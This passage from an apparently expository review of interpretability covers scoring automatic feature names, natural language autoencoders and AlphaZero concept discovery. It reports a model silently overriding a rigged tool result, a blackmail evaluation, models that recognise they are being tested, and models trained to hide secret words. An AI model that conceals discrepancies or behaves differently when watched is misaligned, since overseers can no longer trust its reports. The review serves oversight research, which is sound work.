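To find out, Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well names fit particular passages. The four options ran from "not related to the text" to a full description of why the marked tokens were active. The ratings covered 81 names and 700 passages, with at least five passages per name. This table gives each score's rank correlation with the ratings, where 1 would mean that the score and the people put the names in the same order:

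| Score | What the scorer predicts from the name | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens are the active ones | 0.69 |
| Simulation | The strength of activity on every token | 0.60 |
| Detection | Whether a passage activates the feature | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | The wording of the passage | 0.34 |
| Embedding | Nothing; compares the name with the passage | 0.32 |

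With 81 names, the uncertainty around fuzzing's 0.69 runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.79, so its lead over simulation and detection could be due to chance. The evidence that it beats the bottom two methods is stronger.

Fuzzing probably also benefits from its similarity to the task people were given. They judged whether a name described the active tokens in a passage, and the scorer does much the same in a fuzzing test. Neither task measures how many other passages the name would fit, so the ratings mostly support the scores as measures of recall. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same limitation in similar checks.

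### Models trained to name their own features

A language model can also name a feature without reading any examples. Researchers insert the feature's direction into the model where a word would normally enter, and ask the model what it means. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this well. They used existing names for features of Llama 3.1 8B as the correct answers, taking them from Neuronpedia, a public website that collects features and their names. They tested the trained models on 1,550 features that were not in the training data.

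They scored the new names in two ways. First, another language model, the judge, rated how similar each name was to Neuronpedia's name on a scale from 0 to 1 (multiplied by 100 in the table below). People agreed with the judge 81% of the time. Second, a simulator predicted activity from each name, as in the simulation score.

| Labeller | Similarity to Neuronpedia's name | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
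| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained (better of two versions) | 74.1 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 70.3 | 40.6 |
| Copying the name of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without this training | 40.1 | 36.4 |
| Neuronpedia's own names | 100 | 43.3 |

The trained Llama 3.1 8B wrote names that scored slightly higher in simulation than the names it learned from, by about 1.8 points with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. A second version of the model scored 45.6, and Li and colleagues consider its lead over Neuronpedia's names statistically significant.

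A model trained on Neuronpedia's names can score higher than those names do. One likely reason is that many errors in the names are haphazard. A labeller that read 20 misleading examples may have given one feature a strange name, but a model trained on tens of thousands of names can't reproduce that accident for a feature it has never seen. Instead, it writes the name that usually goes with similar directions. Another possibility is that the simulator, which was also trained on Neuronpedia's names, does best with names typical of that collection.

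A similarity of 76 doesn't mean that about a quarter of the new names are wrong, because when a new name and an old one disagree, the old one may be wrong. Somebody has to check the activating examples to find out. A new name that matches a bad old name also gets the top score.

*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) checks reference names before this kind of test. A language model compares each name with the feature's activating examples and rates how consistent the examples are. It is instructed to be conservative with vague names such as "things", "terms" and "important words". This makes the reference names cleaner, but a score on the features that pass such a filter applies to features that are easy to name. *Beyond Token Scale* instead averages over all 1,000 of its sampled features, including those whose names matched no active text.

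Li and colleagues' main claim, which they call the privileged access hypothesis, is that a model can learn to explain its own computations more accurately than another model can. In explaining ordinary features of Llama 3.1 8B, the much larger Llama 3.1 70B nearly tied with the 8B model itself. The gap was wider when they inserted complete activations rather than single features, with simulation scores of 49.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, 33.8 for the 70B model and 21.1 for Qwen3 8B. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier relative of the target, scored 49.3. The advantage therefore seems to come from similar internal representations, which close relatives also share.

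This labeller needs no examples, which auditors might like, but it takes on the limitations of the outside labellers whose labels it was trained on. Those labels answered the question of what kinds of input activate a direction, so the trained model describes inputs. If the outside labellers consistently failed to mention something, such as a drop in reliability in rarer languages, training would teach the model to leave it out too. The labeller is also a modified copy of the model under audit, which may not reassure an auditor who already distrusts that model.

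### High scores for the wrong reasons

A name can predict a state's activity very well and still mislead a reader about what the state does. According to Paulo and colleagues, *Rigorously assessing natural language explanations of neurons* (Huang and others, 2023) found that the scores then in use didn't capture how well a name predicts the effect of intervening on a neuron. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, an October 2026 survey, argues that claims that features are readable, that they reflect the model's actual computation and that they are useful each need different tests and controls. For instance, a feature that works well in a spam filter may play no part in how the model itself handles spam.

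A high score can also reflect the text more than the model. EleutherAI looked for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. The lab took features whose strong activations involved at most 20 different tokens, put each token among 19 random ones, and checked whether the feature was still active. In the earlier layers of GPT-2, a substantial share of the features in a random sample stayed active. Such a feature is easy to name and should score well, but we learn very little from the name about what the model has learned, because even a network with random weights receives a different input for each token. The protein model with shuffled weights, mentioned in the last section, showed the same thing.

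A name's score is more informative when compared with the score that the same procedure gets on a network with shuffled or random weights. Paulo and colleagues used a different control for their intervention scores, an autoencoder with random features. It can't show how much of a score the text alone would produce, because those features come from the activations of a fully trained model.

Researchers also use average name scores to decide which autoencoder is better. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited this practice for SAEBench, whose naming test follows the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues. He ran the test five times on one autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, with different random choices each time. The scores were quite steady, averaging 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so two single runs have to differ by about 0.016 before the difference means much.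 But when he trained four similar autoencoders that differed in one setting, three times each, the naming test couldn't reliably tell them apart. Only seven of the 34 measures he examined could, and four of those measure reconstruction.

A steady average is also weak evidence about individual names, because an average over $n$ features varies about $\sqrt{n}$ times less than one feature's score. For example, if the test covered 1,000 features, a standard deviation of 0.004 in the average would be compatible with one of about 0.13 for a single feature, which is the figure that would matter to an auditor reading one name.

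As Chanin points out, a score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. He checked other measures in SAEBench against an artificial model with 16,384 features whose directions he knew exactly. He couldn't do this for the naming test, because the artificial features are random directions that don't stand for anything. The nearest substitutes are real features with a checkable meaning, such as the first letter of a word, but few features have one.

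Raters can agree that a name is clear even when it does little to explain the model's output. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) audited names for the features of an autoencoder that works on the matrix a language model uses to turn its final activation into a score for each word in its vocabulary. Each feature therefore corresponds to a list of words. A language model drafted the names from the highest-scoring entries, and one of the researchers checked them. Of 99 names in the paper's figures, the researcher judged 85 readable and the other 14 to be about spelling, spacing or similar matters. Only 66 both described relevant words and supported the interpretation of the figure. One feature whose top words were "happy" and "happily" contributed to the score for "guilty" in a sentence about a jury. Its name was clear but gave little help in explaining why the model favoured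 "guilty".

He and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol three times on the top 20 entries of each feature, without showing it the names or the researcher's ratings, to classify the entries as coherent, mixed or just a matter of token form. The three runs agreed unanimously on 93.4% of 91 features, but the majority verdict matched the researcher's on only 81.8% of the 99 cases. Where they differed, the model usually called the feature coherent. Three runs of one model share its biases, so the first figure measures consistency, and the second is a better guide to how often a person would accept the result. The task was also relatively easy, because twenty vocabulary entries are much simpler to judge than a feature's behaviour over millions of passages, and sorting features into three types is easier than deciding whether a name is right.

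One way to test a scorer is to plant questions with known answers. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) had language models apply written criteria, some of which came from sparse autoencoder features, to texts. They measured how often independent runs agreed and mixed in questions such as how many question marks a sentence contains. If a batch got these wrong, they scored it again. Planted questions can catch a scorer that ignores the text, but not one that misinterprets the name.

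### Names as hypotheses

Defenders of automatic naming can accept most of this and reply that names are useful as a first guess, which is how Jiang and colleagues use them. To find out how two collections of documents differ, they run both through Llama 3.3 70B and compare how often each feature is active. Because some names are bad, they write new ones for the top 200 features, have a language model turn these into at most ten hypotheses, and have a judge check every document for each hypothesised property. A wrong name then leads only to one failed hypothesis. They found that Grok-4 asks for or offers clarification of ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models.

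The method also did well on datasets where the real difference was already known. The top features were scored for similarity to that difference, on a scale where 0.5 means "related" and 1 means "the same". They scored 0.75 on film descriptions sorted by genre and 0.8 on answers written in different tones. Some names described the difference only indirectly. For example, a shift to an "organized" tone showed up as a feature about transitions between questions and answers in educational content.

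Having a judge read the documents works well for discovery, because the conclusion no longer depends on the feature's name. But the judge checks only hypotheses that somebody raises. If a feature for threats is named "formal correspondence" and doesn't reach the top 200, nobody relabels it and no judge looks for threats. That is acceptable for Jiang and colleagues, who want interesting differences and don't claim to have found them all, but not for an auditor who wants to show that something is absent.

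Paulo and colleagues also argue that people can use the scores to tell which names to distrust. They expect some features to have no simple description, and want the pipeline to give these low scores so that people can set them aside or look for a description of their effects. They recommend using several scores because each has different weaknesses. EleutherAI planned to map features with fast methods first, look for disagreements, and send the doubtful cases to slower methods, such as an AI agent that runs its own experiments. This approach is sensible and makes automatic names considerably more useful than a list of names without scores, but it works best for errors that lower at least one score. If all the test passages are in English, a name that fits every English passage but fails in Serbian passes all six tests.

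Paulo and colleagues also suggest using the scores to train better labellers. That would probably raise the scores, but a labeller trained on a balanced test would learn to write the broad names that do well on it. The tests would first need harder inactive passages, and Paulo and colleagues say that how to choose these passages needs more work.

An auditor who starts from someone else's names also depends on which names that person chose to publish. Jiang and colleagues used an autoencoder from Goodfire, an interpretability company. It has 65,536 features, but they found existing names for only 61,521. They think the rest may be missing because Goodfire removed many of the harmful features. If so, an auditor who searched those names for dangerous knowledge would miss much of it.

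## Free-text descriptions in place of a list of named states

An auditor can avoid depending on somebody else's list of names by using a tool that describes a whole activation in a few sentences, rather than splitting it into features and looking up each one's name. This approach needs no dictionary, so no concept goes missing because it never got its own feature or because a company withheld its name.

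The drawback of free-text descriptions is that each one covers only the activation at one token of one conversation, so it can't be tested on other passages and needs some other kind of evidence. A feature's name is a claim about every input, so a scorer can test it on thousands of passages and calculate its precision and recall.

### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, test how well a text describes an activation by turning the text back into an activation. Their *natural language autoencoder*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into text, and the *reconstructor* turns the text into an activation. If the reconstructed activation is close to the original,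 the text must have carried much of the original's information.

The verbalizer is a full copy of the model. Its prompt contains a placeholder token and asks for a description of a vector in four or five short passages. The activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces the numbers that would normally represent the placeholder token. The verbalizer then writes its description one token at a time.

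The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description inside another fixed prompt. A learned matrix and a learned constant then convert its activation at the last token into a guess at the original. With $h$ for the original activation, $z$ for the description, $V$ for the verbalizer and $R$ for the reconstructor, training tries to make this loss small:

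$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2 .$$

This is the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation, over many activations and over the descriptions that the verbalizer might write for each. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so only its direction matters. They report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*,

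$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For example, if activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and the rebuilt ones have an average squared distance of 0.15 from the originals, the FVE is 0.7.

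Training from plain copies of the model was unstable. The verbalizer had never received an activation where it expected a word, and it wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start with supervised training. They cut off passages at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. For a passage of Korean history that breaks off at "Annals of the Jos", Claude's list included the need to complete the dynasty's name. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This stage brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Claude sees only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what the activation contains.

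In the next stage, the two copies train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the real activations from the verbalizer's descriptions. The verbalizer's output is a sequence of separate words, which can't be adjusted slightly to reduce the error, so it learns by reinforcement learning instead. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, descriptions with smaller reconstruction errors get higher rewards, and training makes the better ones more likely.

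Nothing in the loss requires readable English. In some early runs without the supervised stage, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore add a penalty that, as Šekrst and Geld explain, measures how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have moved from those it had after the supervised stage (their Kullback–Leibler divergence). Training trades this penalty off against the reward. The penalty keeps the writing style close to Claude's summaries, but it doesn't measure whether any sentence is true.

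The trained autoencoders reach a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half of reinforcement learning on 16 high-end processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

People can also use the verbalizer to name the features of a sparse autoencoder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave it the direction of a single feature instead of a whole activation, and it sometimes produced a reasonable name. They call the experiment "super unscientific" and don't know why it works.

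Unlike a natural language autoencoder, an *activation oracle* answers a researcher's question about an activation, such as what language the text is in. It learns from questions with known answers, while the autoencoder learns by reconstruction. Oracles are convenient for an auditor who knows what to ask, but a question can also prompt a plausible guess. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to ten percentage points. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

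### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Earlier research found that Claude Haiku 3.5 represents possible rhymes before it writes the line that will end in one of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for the same thing in Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model. They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break, before it wrote the second line, mentioned a rabbit several times. The description also quoted a phrase about wearing a white jacket that isn't in the prompt.

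To find out whether the rabbit in the description corresponded to anything the model used, they intervened in four steps:

1. Edit the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese".
2. Run the reconstructor on the original description and on the edited one, and subtract the first result from the second to get a vector $\Delta$.
3. Add $\Delta$ to the model's real activation at the line break, scaled to a chosen share $\alpha$ of that activation's length: $h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \, \Delta / \lVert \Delta \rVert$.
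4. Let the model finish the couplet.

The subtraction removes what the two reconstructions share, including many of the reconstructor's errors. Once $\alpha$ reached 0.5, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers reported a success rate of roughly 50%. Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

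This is decent evidence that the description is connected to what the model does, though the added vector might just make the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere. Replacing the activation at the line break with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked on Haiku 3.5, using an autoencoder trained at the layer where the earlier research had located the planning. In Opus, much of the plan may therefore lie in other layers or at other tokens.

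Another experiment avoids the problem with "mouse". The prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions for the token at the end of the formula, then added the resulting vector at that token. Odd answers became much more common, and the increase was larger than with a random vector. The edit doesn't contain any odd number, so the vector must have done more than promote a word. However, small changes to the prompt changed the answers, and the researchers had trouble reproducing the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

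### Which claims hold up

The white jacket is a *confabulation*, a fluent but false claim in a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied confabulations about the input, which anyone can check against the text. They ran the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims and judge them. Haiku was generally reliable but sometimes made mistakes.

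In *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026), 64% of claims about a text's theme held up, compared with 28% of claims about named people, places and other entities, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. False claims were usually related to the text. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real source that the passage doesn't cite. Auditors often need the kind of specific claim that held up least often.

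Repetition can help a reader decide which claims to believe. The researchers described the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims in the final description were more likely to be true if they also appeared in earlier ones. The descriptions aren't independent, though, since neighbouring activations have a lot in common and the same verbalizer describes all of them.

The other sign is how much a claim contributes to the reconstruction. Deleting a true claim from a description raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. These differences were clear on average but noisy in individual transcripts, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.

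Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading free-text descriptions for themes, then testing any hypothesis they suggest in another way. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and used that instead of the tool's result, and a graph of which features contributed to the answer supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took them as a sign that it registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.

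All of these statistics are about claims that people can check against the text. Claims about what the model intends or suspects could be more accurate than these, or less.

### Does the model represent that it is being tested?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. A model that behaves well in a test it recognises may behave differently in real use. Some models state their suspicion openly, but Anthropic also wanted to detect suspicion that models don't state. In one test, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer and didn't. Its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but one free-text description of its latent state included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

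Nobody can look up what the model represents about being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three changes that should raise or lower its awareness and checked whether the descriptions changed to match. For each transcript, they described the activations at 50 randomly chosen tokens of the model's response. A language model graded each description, and a transcript counted as aware if at least one of its 50 descriptions mentioned a test. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they graded by hand.

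The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. The grader flagged two of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that the measure was 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1% on ordinary conversations with Claude.

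To steer the model, the researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and its activations on a matched control prompt. Adding this difference to the model's activations raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.

Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look like ordinary requests. For example, a multiple-choice question about a chemical spectrum became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The measure fell or stayed the same for every evaluation, but several differences were within the noise.

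The rates themselves don't mean much. If one description in a hundred mentioned a test by accident, independently of the others, the any-of-50 rule would flag about 40% of transcripts. Only two of the 50 control transcripts were flagged, so accidents are much rarer than that, but the true rate of flagged control transcripts could still be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation slightly above 5% is therefore weak evidence on its own, but a difference between 26% and under 1% is hard to explain by chance. The measure also misses cases. On the blackmail evaluation, its rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response that runs to thousands.

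### The identification objection

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is a good explanation. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Training rewards a description for how well the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it.
2. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor only needs text that identifies it, meaning text that tells it apart from other activations.
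3. Text can identify an activation and still be false about what the activation does in the model.
4. So a high reconstruction score is not evidence that a description is right about what the activation does.

The description in their example has two parts, a claim that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and a claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim alone may be enough to locate the activation, in which case deleting the second would leave the score unchanged. Replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new wording moved the rebuilt vector. They compare this to a witness whose description is good enough to pick a suspect out of a lineup but doesn't establish what the suspect did.

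Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept the premise about training, noting that nothing in the loss requires a description to be related in meaning to the activation. The premises about identification are claims about how these systems work in practice, and several outside experiments provide relevant evidence.

Zhang and Turner repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, but asked Claude for false summaries in the supervised stage. After reinforcement learning, this autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for one that started from normal summaries. Only 0.7% of the claims made by the autoencoder trained on false summaries were true of the text. For the normal one, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. Even the false summaries almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which may explain much of the high FVE. When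 the researchers trained on only the final paragraph of each summary, which was about the last word, the FVE still reached 0.67.

Reinforcement learning did remove some false content. In another version, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer dropped this sentence within 100 training steps, presumably because it used up space and gave the reconstructor no information about the activation. A false claim that varies with the text can survive because it still helps identify the activation.

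In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed specific claims one at a time in descriptions from a released autoencoder for the same small model. The reconstruction depended noticeably on only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. This is a lower bound, because a control test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether the reconstructor can identify the right description and whether it can detect a false claim. The reconstructor picked the right description over descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it picked the original over a copy with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", only 60.2% of the time, which is within the margin of error of chance (50%). Changing one claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees on average,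 while light rewording that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees.

Denamganaï's result probably overstates the problem, because the test is only valid if the original description was true. In Zhang and Turner's experiments on a model of the same size and family, most claims were false. If a claim was already false before it was changed, the test compared two false claims, and we should expect an even split.

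Together, these results are good evidence for the premises about identification, at least for small models. The claims made by the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 are true far more often, even though its FVE is lower, at 0.61, so a higher FVE also doesn't mean that an autoencoder is more accurate.

The best reply in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' results is that true claims contribute more to the reconstruction than false ones. Šekrst and Geld answer that true claims about a text are usually also the closest to it in meaning, which would explain why false but related claims contribute more than unrelated ones. The experiment deleted only claims about the input, so it doesn't test claims about what the model is doing. And if the score penalized false claims, the rate of confabulation should have fallen during training, but it stayed roughly flat.

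The "mouse" and "penalty" experiments test a description by changing the model and watching its output. Šekrst and Geld accept that the experiments show a causal connection, but point out that this evidence came from the steering. The reconstruction score would have been just as high for a word that produced the same reconstruction but described the activation wrongly. They also suggest a more modest reading of the "penalty" result, in which the added vector may work like a new line in the prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. In that case, the experiment shows that the model can act on the edited text, but it doesn't establish that the original activation represented a belief about rewards.

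The objection applies to the score but not to the whole method. A description that survives an intervention deserves some trust, and the reconstructor makes such interventions easy. Šekrst and Geld propose editing a claim about what a state does, checking whether the rebuilt activation changes and, if it does, steering the model with the difference. They would list claims that have not passed such a test separately, as hypotheses.

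Their objection is harder to answer for evaluation awareness. They argue that the three changes show only that some state tracks the difference between tests and real use, and this could be a state for artificial prompts or benchmark formatting. Some descriptions that the grader counted as aware do fit this reading, such as one that mentions the format of SWE-bench tasks. The steering results are harder to explain this way, since the vector came from a prompt that stated outright that the model was being tested. But a state that represents the topic of testing would also respond to that vector, whether or not the model "believed" it was in a test. Nobody has planted a known answer in a production model, so there is nothing to check the description against.

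### Reading the activation or guessing from the text

A verbalizer could also write good descriptions by inferring the likely input text and summarising it. An auditor who already has the text would learn little from the summary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on most of the tests they use to track training.

Models with a planted secret offer a better test. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes twelve models that researchers trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. Verbalizers trained on the original models named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions without further training. They could have guessed some of these words from the hints in the text.

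Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, also studied models with secret words, but gave the verbalizer the difference between the activations of the altered and original models. This recovered the word for most of the models. If both models read the same text, the subtraction should remove much of what their activations share, so the result is harder to explain as a summary of the text. But the method requires a copy of the model from before the change, which an outside auditor may not have.

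## When human words and learned states do not match

All the naming methods described so far assume that ordinary language has words for what the model has learned. If it doesn't, even a labeller with unlimited examples and perfect judgement can't write a good name. A state may be finer or coarser than any word. It may cover part of what each of several words covers. Or it may stand for something nobody has thought of.

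Precision and recall look different in these cases. In this illustrative table, the labeller gives each state the best single word available:

| | Passages the word fits | Passages that activate the state | Passages in both groups | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State finer than the word | 400 | 100 | 100 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| State coarser than the word | 100 | 400 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
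| State cuts across words | 100 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A state for a new concept would have scores like those in the last row, so the scores alone can't identify it. The labeller has to try longer names. "Refund requests from customers who have complained before" may fit a state that is finer than "refund requests", and a list joined by "or" may fit one that is coarser or covers parts of what several words mean. If the concept is new, each added clause covers more of the examples the labeller has seen, but the name still fails on unseen ones.

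Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) explain in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* why words and states would often differ in how specific they are. People keep words that are specific enough to be informative and general enough to be reusable, while a network's states don't have to be useful in conversation. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would almost never come up, and a word like "thing" tells a listener very little.

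### Concepts that an AI invents

Byrnes expects the worst mismatches in systems that keep learning as they run (*continual learning*). In one of his examples, an AI has learned that demand curves usually slope down, then finds that many studies show no job losses from a minimum wage. It refines its understanding to account for both. Economists already have a word for one possible reconciliation, "monopsony", a market where employers have the power to set wages. The AI might arrive at a different one that has no word, and then build further concepts on it.

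Byrnes compares judging such an AI's thoughts to trying to tell how Magnus Carlsen is doing in a chess game from a database dump of the connections in his brain. A reader objected that people wouldn't need to interpret the thoughts if the AI also learned to predict things they understand, such as the future climate. Byrnes revised the passage to allow for a scorecard with items like honesty. But a scorecard is a kind of reporter, and like the one in the diamond vault, it might show only what people would believe.

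### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In chess, researchers have recovered some concepts of this kind. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, studied a Google DeepMind program that plays better than any person and learned without human games. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers took a continuation that the search preferred and one that it rejected, and looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activations that separates them:

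$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t .$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations $t$ moves into the preferred and rejected continuations. Minimising the sum of absolute values keeps most of $v$ at zero, as the sparsity penalty does in a sparse autoencoder. (In practice, the fit also needs a margin or a similar condition, since $v = 0$ satisfies the inequality trivially.)

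*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, tested the approach on concepts that people already had names for. On new positions, the directions satisfied 99% of the inequalities for concepts describing which pieces were on the board, 92% for a set of strategic themes, and 76% for concepts taken from another chess program, Stockfish. A random direction would satisfy about half.

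Schut and colleagues looked for new concepts only in positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero chose different moves. They then applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept. They trained this version on some of those positions and tested it on others, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games could rebuild its direction better than patterns from human games could. It removed 27.1% of the rest.

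The students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
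| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the counts imply at least 0.3 if the concepts are independent. With a standard error of 0.3, the gain would still be more than 2.5 standard errors above zero.

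The cause of the grandmasters' gain is less clear. When Schut and colleagues trained the weaker version of AlphaZero, the concept's positions helped much more than random positions from AlphaZero's games. The researchers did not run this comparison with the grandmasters. They acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for counterintuitive moves, but they think players this experienced are less susceptible to that.

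The researchers taught the concepts without naming them, and their attempts at description show why. In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero moved the bishop further, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to give up a queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive goals. Even a strong player would probably not find the bishop move from that description. The researchers also admit that it isn't obvious what the concept's puzzles have in common.

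The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before studying this concept and two of four afterward, so the examples conveyed something that the description did not. But an auditor can't search for a concept defined only by a set of puzzles. A few puzzles may also fit several concepts, so the grandmaster may have learned a different one from AlphaZero's.

### Coining new words

Schut and colleagues remark that a novel concept may need a new term. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new terms routinely, even for states that look familiar. For example, OpenAI researchers found a single neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and people called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather call its concept $\text{sentiment}_M$, with M for machine, to remind readers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

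One objection to coining new words for learned states is that a long enough sentence can describe anything. That may be true, but relying on such sentences would be like giving up the word "house" and repeating its definition every time, which would also mean losing words like "houseboat" and "courthouse".

Hewitt and colleagues teach a language model a new word by adding a token to its vocabulary and training only that token's embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before unless somebody uses the word. In one experiment, Gemma rated several of its own answers to each question, and they trained the word to stand for what separated the best from the worst. When they asked for "extremely" good answers in this sense, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. The word has some effect, but a person can learn little from it about what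 Gemma prefers.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, went further and asked the model what its new words meant. They trained seven words in Gemma 3 4B, each on 2,100 examples of a certain kind of answer. They then replaced each word in the prompt with the model's own account of it and checked whether the answers still changed in the same way. This table gives the share of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples that each version closed:

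| Kind of answer | New word | Longer description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Uses "like" often | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

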